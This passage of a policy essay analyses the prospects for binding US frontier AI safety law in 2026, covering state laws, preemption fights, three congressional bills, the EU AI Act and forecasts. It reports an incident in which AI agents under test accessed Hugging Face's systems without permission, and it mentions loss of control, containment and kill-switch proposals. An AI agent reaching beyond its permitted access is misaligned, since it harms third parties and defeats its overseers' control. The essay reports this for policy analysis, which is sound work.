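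Cities have less freedom than states to regulate AI. California's law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves frontier AI regulation to the state. So no city in either state could regulate those risks the way Cambridge regulated gene splicing in 1977.

### A patchwork or a national standard

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as adding to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, says the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center also expects many companies to comply with the strictest common standard.

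The second view seems more accurate for these laws. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit will have met most of what all three states require. Filing with three agencies is inconvenient, but it is hardly a reason to redesign a model. State laws on how businesses use AI, in hiring for example, vary much more and are closer to a real patchwork.

The three laws also allow for a future federal law. New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois can do the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state model as a basis for a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism".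 More states may join, since Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites those bills as signs of an emerging consensus.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them without replacing them with a federal safety law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In late 2025 supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

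President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal framework. A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department would have to base its challenges on the Constitution or existing federal statutes. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. In August, KPMG wrote that it was still unclear whether the government would challenge any of the three frontier laws.

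The next attempt offered new federal standards in exchange for overriding some state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three.

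Like the state laws, the draft required large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and it set penalties of up to $1 million a day. But it would have frozen state law on model development for three years, and nobody knew how capable models would be by the end of that period. The expiry date gave only limited reassurance, since Congress has repeatedly renewed the nuclear liability cap it passed in 1957.

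The draft offered companies preemption, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour still opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The trade was similar to the one that produced the chemicals law, but it offered a much stronger federal power in return for overriding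 the states. The senators had published no text, and by October they were far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

The election of 3 November changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and will control both chambers from January. By 20 November, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal floor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would create a federal regulator but leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

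The election was probably not the only reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had been running advertisements in Trahan's home state since June urging her to drop preemption. Well before the election, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote had also shown how few members wanted to defend overriding the states with nothing in return.

### The argument over a single rule

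Obernolte supported the June draft on the grounds that a clear federal framework would promote innovation, protect Americans from new risks and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan's office argued that standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". The president's December 2025 order emphasized cost more and called for limits on fragmented and "onerous" state rules.

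The argument about expertise is the strongest of these. Classified testing of whether a model can help build a weapon needs the national security agencies, and no state has an equivalent. People in every state also use the same models, so an incident that begins in Texas can cause harm in Ohio. But neither point requires federal law to bar stricter state rules. The federal government can run the tests and set a minimum standard while states add to it, as they do for chemical plants.

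Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the June draft turned the minimum that states had set into a maximum, and that states had been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed accepting preemption in exchange. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said.

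In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. He wanted Congress to fix the draft instead of abandoning it.

The chemicals case supports Carson's point about the backstop well. State laws protected people for years while the federal statute barely worked, and they then helped to produce a better federal statute. A federal ceiling on state rules in 2003 would have removed much of the pressure for reform. But state legislatures can make poor technical judgments, and a company cannot easily train a different model for each state.

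The three state laws are so similar that a national copy of them would save developers little, so the companies' demand for one rule is more reasonable as a worry about future laws than as a complaint about existing ones. California has since unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If California enacted them, developers would face duties that no other state imposes, and some of these duties would probably apply to models that people use across the country. None of the three December bills in Congress would prevent California from doing so.

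## What these factors predict for binding AI safety law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing accessed the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without permission. No earlier AI incident had come as close to being a focusing event. The breach was sudden and showed that greater harm was possible, as Birkland's definition requires. It fits less well with his condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in mid-July, but OpenAI did not publish its technical report until late August, and the report left out details that senators wanted.

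The incident killed no one and left no wreckage for television crews to film. In that respect it resembles the 1985 leak at Institute, West Virginia, more than the Exxon Valdez spill. It mattered mainly because it made a reassuring argument harder to defend, in this case that a company losing control of its own AI was a hypothetical problem.

### The response in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, about a week after the news broke. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Penalties could reach $2 million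 a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that defied a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors could write the bill quickly partly because they left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide the hardest question, which companies, models and incidents the bill would cover.

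The FRONTIER Act reached the House on the same day, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors had released the original draft on 4 June, about six weeks before news of the incident broke, so the incident did not produce the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. Frontier AI therefore had a pending bill before its focusing event, as drugs and oil spills did.

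By August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, connects the request to the Hugging Face incident. Congress had similarly widened the drug and oil spill bills after disasters.

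Older proposals had made less progress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this with earlier voluntary arrangements. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office. Neither bill passed the Senate, and the Hawley bill remained stalled after the July incident, although its main sponsor led the Senate's inquiry into the incident.

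Hawley opened that inquiry on 10 September. His letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and asked 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, which was better suited to asking questions than to writing an AI law.

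The letter also drew on warnings from inside the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week, saying that it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Around the same time, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

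The hearing on 30 September was more useful than most because witnesses and senators discussed what a law should contain. Altman declined an invitation to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley's view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and consumer law might cover an incident like this one but would lead to years of confusing cases. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness, when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and called the recent incidents "our warning shots."

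Pressure from outside Congress came largely from groups that already existed for other reasons, so their campaigning on AI was what Olson calls a by-product. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed.

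Warnings from scientists produced only guidelines in the 1970s. A press release from Rep. Whitesides links a new bill on monitoring self-improving AI to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The biologists of 1974 also warned about their own work, but within three years many of them had concluded that the danger was small. The evidence on AI has so far pointed toward greater danger, which gives legislators less reason to lose interest.

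Companies that expect a law have good reason to try to write it. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Hearings, letters and new bills take legislators little effort, so they are weak evidence that a binding law will follow. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion of AI spending over three years, but Congress did little in response, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly.

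### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December Congress had three detailed frontier AI proposals before it. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on 2 December. The table compares the three proposals, taking the FRONTIER Act's penalties and deadlines from its July version.

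| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency halts |
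| Liability | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day | Relies on licensing more than on lawsuits | Developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders |
| Start | Three sets of rules due within 180 days | Licensing has to wait for the new regulator | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards. Companies would still write their own safety frameworks, as they do under the state laws, but the frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation with access to their unredacted records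 at any time. If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The July text also made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Developers have reason to like that clause, because it would probably have prevented a repeat of the secret export order against Anthropic in June, at least if the government's reason was catastrophic risk.

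The verification scheme has the same weakness as Responsible Care, because the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it. The July text dealt with this by having the Under Secretary license the organisations and by asking Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the organisations were still independent of the industry. Licensing helps because losing a licence is worse for an organisation than losing a client. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government evaluators, but the government must be able to hire enough of them, and Commerce's testing center is already short of money.

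MONITOR is the closest to nuclear licensing because no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. That argument is useful to the bill's sponsor, because a president who informally holds up models may find it awkward to oppose doing so by law. Schiff's own case for legislation was mainly that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for independent monitors inside every AI company, not only those that volunteer.

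SAFE AI goes the furthest of the three and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Developers would have to meet government safety standards. They would be liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties, which is close to what Hawley and Ohm discussed in September. The testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, described the bill more modestly, as clear rules and "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

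The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its bipartisan sponsorship. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, was still talking to her in December but had not joined the new version. The main change was that the bill no longer overrides state laws, which satisfied the safety groups but seems to have lost Trahan her Republican partner. Similarly, no version of the preemption clause in the 1977 gene-splicing bills could satisfy both Kennedy and the universities.

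### The president and the new Congress

President Trump opposes new AI safety legislation. As early as June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. A bill that he vetoes needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, normally 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for a bill, its supporters would still need up to

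290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans and 67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans.

They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. A popular bill might get those votes, since Maloy's sponsorship, Hawley's inquiry and the Senate's refusal in 2025 to block state AI laws show that some Republicans want regulation. But getting 31 Republicans to override their own president's veto would be much harder than finding one Republican sponsor.

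Control of Congress matters more for what comes before a vote. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and reach the floor. They will also choose which scandal to pursue, and AI safety will have to compete with other issues for their attention. In the first week of December, the hearings that drew the most attention were about whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China, and lawmakers were already planning more. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out her own six-principle framework for frontier AI in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She may prefer it to other people's bills.

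The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, but this is only a minor inconvenience if the text is finished.

Party competition could still push the president towards a law, as it pushed Nixon on clean air. Moran, the Republican behind the kill switch bill, wrote in December that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028, and Trahan told Democrats not to wait until then. If one party's candidates start to gain from the issue, the other party's candidates will find it harder to defend voluntary measures.

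### The European law that had no disaster behind it

The European Union already has a binding AI law, and work on it began without an AI disaster. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The nearest thing to a disaster was a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, but the Commission had been working on AI legislation for more than a year by then, so the scandal can have done little more than supply an example.

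Two features of the EU explain most of the rest, and the first is its long practice of regulating products. Since 1985 it has regulated goods such as toys, machinery and lifts by the same method. A law sets out essential safety requirements, private standards bodies work out the technical details, and a manufacturer that meets the requirements puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every member state. The Commission applied this method to AI. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, for example one that screens job applicants, must manage its risks, test it, document it and allow for human oversight before the system can carry the mark. The drafters had a template that officials, companies and courts already knew, so they did not need a pending bill.

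The other feature is the single market. The EU treaties allow laws that stop differences between national rules from obstructing trade, and the Commission argued that some countries were already considering AI laws of their own. American companies make a similar complaint about state laws. In Europe, though, the institution that wanted uniform rules also wrote the safety duties, so a company that disliked the duties could not easily ask for uniformity alone, as opponents of state AI laws did in Congress in 2025.

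The act's rules for frontier models did follow a sudden but harmless event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models, and in 2023 the European Parliament added duties for their developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct, but negotiators settled on binding duties that December. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it came into force that August, a little over three years after the proposal.

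A developer must now evaluate its most capable models, reduce the risks it finds, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, but the duties are binding whether or not they sign it.

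In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules in its AI Act, partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 |
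| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside products such as machinery and lifts, originally due in August 2027 |

The postponement shows that a law's duties can be delayed even after it passes. Europe's general duties on high-risk uses will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

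The European case shows that a binding AI law can pass without a disaster. Congress may still need a disaster to act, because the United States has no general template for product safety law and no equivalent of the European Commission, whose job includes proposing laws. Under the European law, American developers that sell there already have to do much of what the FRONTIER Act would require, so a similar American law would add less to their costs than it would have in 2023.

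Britain had passed no general AI law by late 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that such principles should come before a British bill. Ministers could regulate gene splicing in 1978 without a new Act, but no British regulator has similarly clear power over frontier models. International principles do not bind companies until a legislature puts them into law. Waiting for them therefore makes a binding British rule in 2027 unlikely.

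### Scoring the factors

The table applies the historical patterns to federal law on frontier AI. Here, "binding" means a statute, or a rule made under one, that imposes safety duties on developers and penalises violations. A law that only made the Commerce Department's testing center permanent would not count.

| Factor | Historical pattern | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
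| Disaster | The fast statutes mostly followed sudden harm that anyone could see | A serious breach with no deaths and little visible damage | Weakly towards a law |
| Pending bill | Nearly all the fast statutes built on a bill or scheme that already existed | Three detailed proposals, which must start again in January | Strongly towards |
| Agency jurisdiction | Congress often does nothing when an agency can act under an old statute | No agency has clear power over models, and committees compete for the subject | Towards, but slowly |
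| Industry structure | A few firms facing high costs resist unless a law gives them something | Developers disagree, and the December proposals offer them little in exchange | Against |
| Voluntary programme | It can delay a law if the public sees progress | The White House accord has deadlines in December and January | Against, for now |
| State laws | Conflicting laws make firms ask for a national rule | Three similar laws, which none of the December proposals would override | Weakly towards |
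| Elected officials | A statute needs the president's signature or two-thirds of Congress | President opposed, Democrats in control of Congress from January | Against while he remains opposed |

Four rows point towards a law and three against, but the count is a poor guide because the president's opposition can be decisive. Even if almost every other factor is favourable, a bill will fail if he vetoes it and Congress cannot override him.

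The rows also affect each other. A fatal accident would change the first row, and it would also weaken the case for relying on the accord, give companies a reason to settle for a law they can shape, and make a veto riskier for the president. Without an accident, each month in which the companies meet their deadlines strengthens the case for waiting. The same table can therefore support a pessimistic forecast for a year without a fatal accident and an optimistic one for the year after one.

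The state laws have mixed effects on the chance of a federal law, which a single table row doesn't show. They encourage Congress by showing that companies can operate under disclosure duties, but they also make a federal law less urgent because they already bind the largest developers. The December proposals would add federal duties without removing state ones, so companies that wanted a single rule have lost their main reason to support a federal bill.

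### Predictions that events could prove wrong

The five fast statutes in the table of delays passed between 3 and 22 months after the news broke, with a median of 8 months. Counted from July 2026, the median delay would end in March 2027 and the longest in May 2028. Congress's order on process safety came 71 months after Bhopal, and the same delay would end in June 2032. The five fast statutes are all cases where a law passed, so their delays only show how long a law takes if one passes.

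**If there is no worse incident and the president stays opposed, no binding federal safety statute will pass by the end of May 2028.** This prediction has the most support. If a statute does pass under those conditions, the table gives too much weight to visible harm, because insiders' warnings and an incident that killed nobody will have led to a binding law, which usually took deaths or an oil-covered coast.

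If an AI system kills people or shuts down an essential service, and the public can trace the harm to a particular developer, a binding statute is somewhat more likely than not to follow within 22 months. Most of its text will come from bills that already exist. Imperial Sugar and Deepwater Horizon met similar conditions and produced no new safety statute, but in both cases an agency could have written rules without one. No agency has that power over frontier models, which is the main reason to expect a different result.

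**If the companies meet the accord's deadlines, the White House task force will not recommend new binding duties.** This prediction will be tested first, because the task force's time runs out in early February. It would be wrong if the task force asked Congress for a statute like one of the December proposals. Such a request would matter far more than any hearing, because it would suggest that the president was prepared to sign one.

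**If Congress passes a binding AI safety law while the president is lukewarm, it will be part of a larger bill.** Congress used larger bills to require rules on process safety and pathogen transfers, and to set OSHA's deadline for a rule on bloodborne infections. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice for AI. A separate frontier AI act that he signed willingly would prove this prediction wrong.

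**If California enacts its proposals for emergency shutdowns or monitors inside laboratories, the large developers will campaign harder for a federal law that overrides state ones.** The history of chemical regulation suggests that companies become much more interested in a federal law when state laws start to force changes to their products. The prediction is wrong if developers comply and treat the federal bills as they did before.

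If Congress orders a regulator to write frontier AI rules within 180 days, the regulator will miss at least one of the deadlines. OSHA and the EPA both missed their deadlines for process safety rules, and a new office would have to recruit staff before it could write any rules.

Together, these factors make a binding federal law by the end of 2027 possible but less likely than not. Some of the predictions could come true for reasons unrelated to the factors. If no binding law passes by May 2028, for example, the cause might be a recession or a war that took up Congress's time, and the first prediction would deserve little credit.

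### Objections

**There are too few cases.** All five fast statutes built on a pending bill or an existing scheme, which sounds like a rule. But suppose that in truth only 55% of the statutes that follow disasters had such a start. A random sample of five would still show it every time in about one try in twenty, because

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The five cases are also not a random sample, but the argument for each factor does not rest only on counting cases. A finished text clearly saves time, and a company has an obvious reason to spend money to avoid a costly law. In several cases the participants described these reasons themselves. This is enough to say whether a factor makes binding law more or less likely, but not to give a precise probability.

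AI is a general-purpose technology. A boiler has one use and fails in a few known ways, but the same AI model can draft a letter or help someone break into a computer. No statute regulates electricity or software as a whole, and the attempt to write one rule for combustible dust failed partly because the dust is found in so many industries. The breadth of AI's uses would be a strong objection to a law covering all of them, and the delays to Europe's high-risk rules support that objection.

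The American proposals are narrower. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and a short list of catastrophic risks, so its heaviest duties would fall on a handful of companies, as with reactor licensing. Its weakness is that the computing threshold will become outdated, as lists of pathogens do. Under the July summary, the regulator could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentioned no power to lower them, which the regulator would need if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

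**A law would help China.** At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place," and Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents run loose. Gallego makes a fair point about China's interest in control, but a government can restrict what its citizens use and still race to build stronger models for itself.

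Rivalry has not always prevented regulation, and it helped to produce the nuclear licensing law of 1954. But the rivalry argument can get particular clauses removed. Testing and incident reports slow a company down a little, while the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of a model's capabilities is meant to slow it down. If that bill advances, its sponsors will probably have to give up this power first, even though its supporters consider it the most important part.

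**The delays before earlier laws still seem relevant to AI, even though the technology changes every few months.** The FRONTIER Act was drafted quickly, which gives some support to the view that AI law won't follow the timetable that chemical safety law did after the 1984 accident. But AI has sped up only the drafting. Committees, floor time and the president's signature work as they did in 1990, and since July none of the frontier safety bills has become law.

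The objection is much stronger as a doubt about whether a law would arrive in time. If the president signed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, eight months after the incident, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. At the hearing in September 2026, Hobbhahn said that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. On that timeline, the limits on automated research would take effect around the time companies could first do without human researchers. The emergency powers would start earlier, but they could be used only if someone noticed an emergency.

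**The harm may not be visible, or may leave no chance to respond.** Focusing events lead to laws because people see the damage. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey worried at the hearing that companies may never report many incidents involving AI agents, and Hobbhahn said that researchers had already found a model whose recorded reasoning humans could not fully understand. A growing loss of control could therefore go unrecorded, like the laboratory infections that no agency counts. And if the first unmistakable disaster were large enough, there might be no functioning Congress to pass a statute within the forecast 22 months.

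Legislatures have sometimes acted before any harm, as Congress did on nuclear power and the EU did on AI. But the nuclear companies needed a law before they could do business, and the European Commission had a template to work from. More practically, a law can make hidden failures visible, as the register of toxic releases did. The state AI laws do this only in part, since they leave out loss of control that injures nobody. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act listed loss of control without requiring an injury, so under its terms the government would probably hear about another breach like the one in July.
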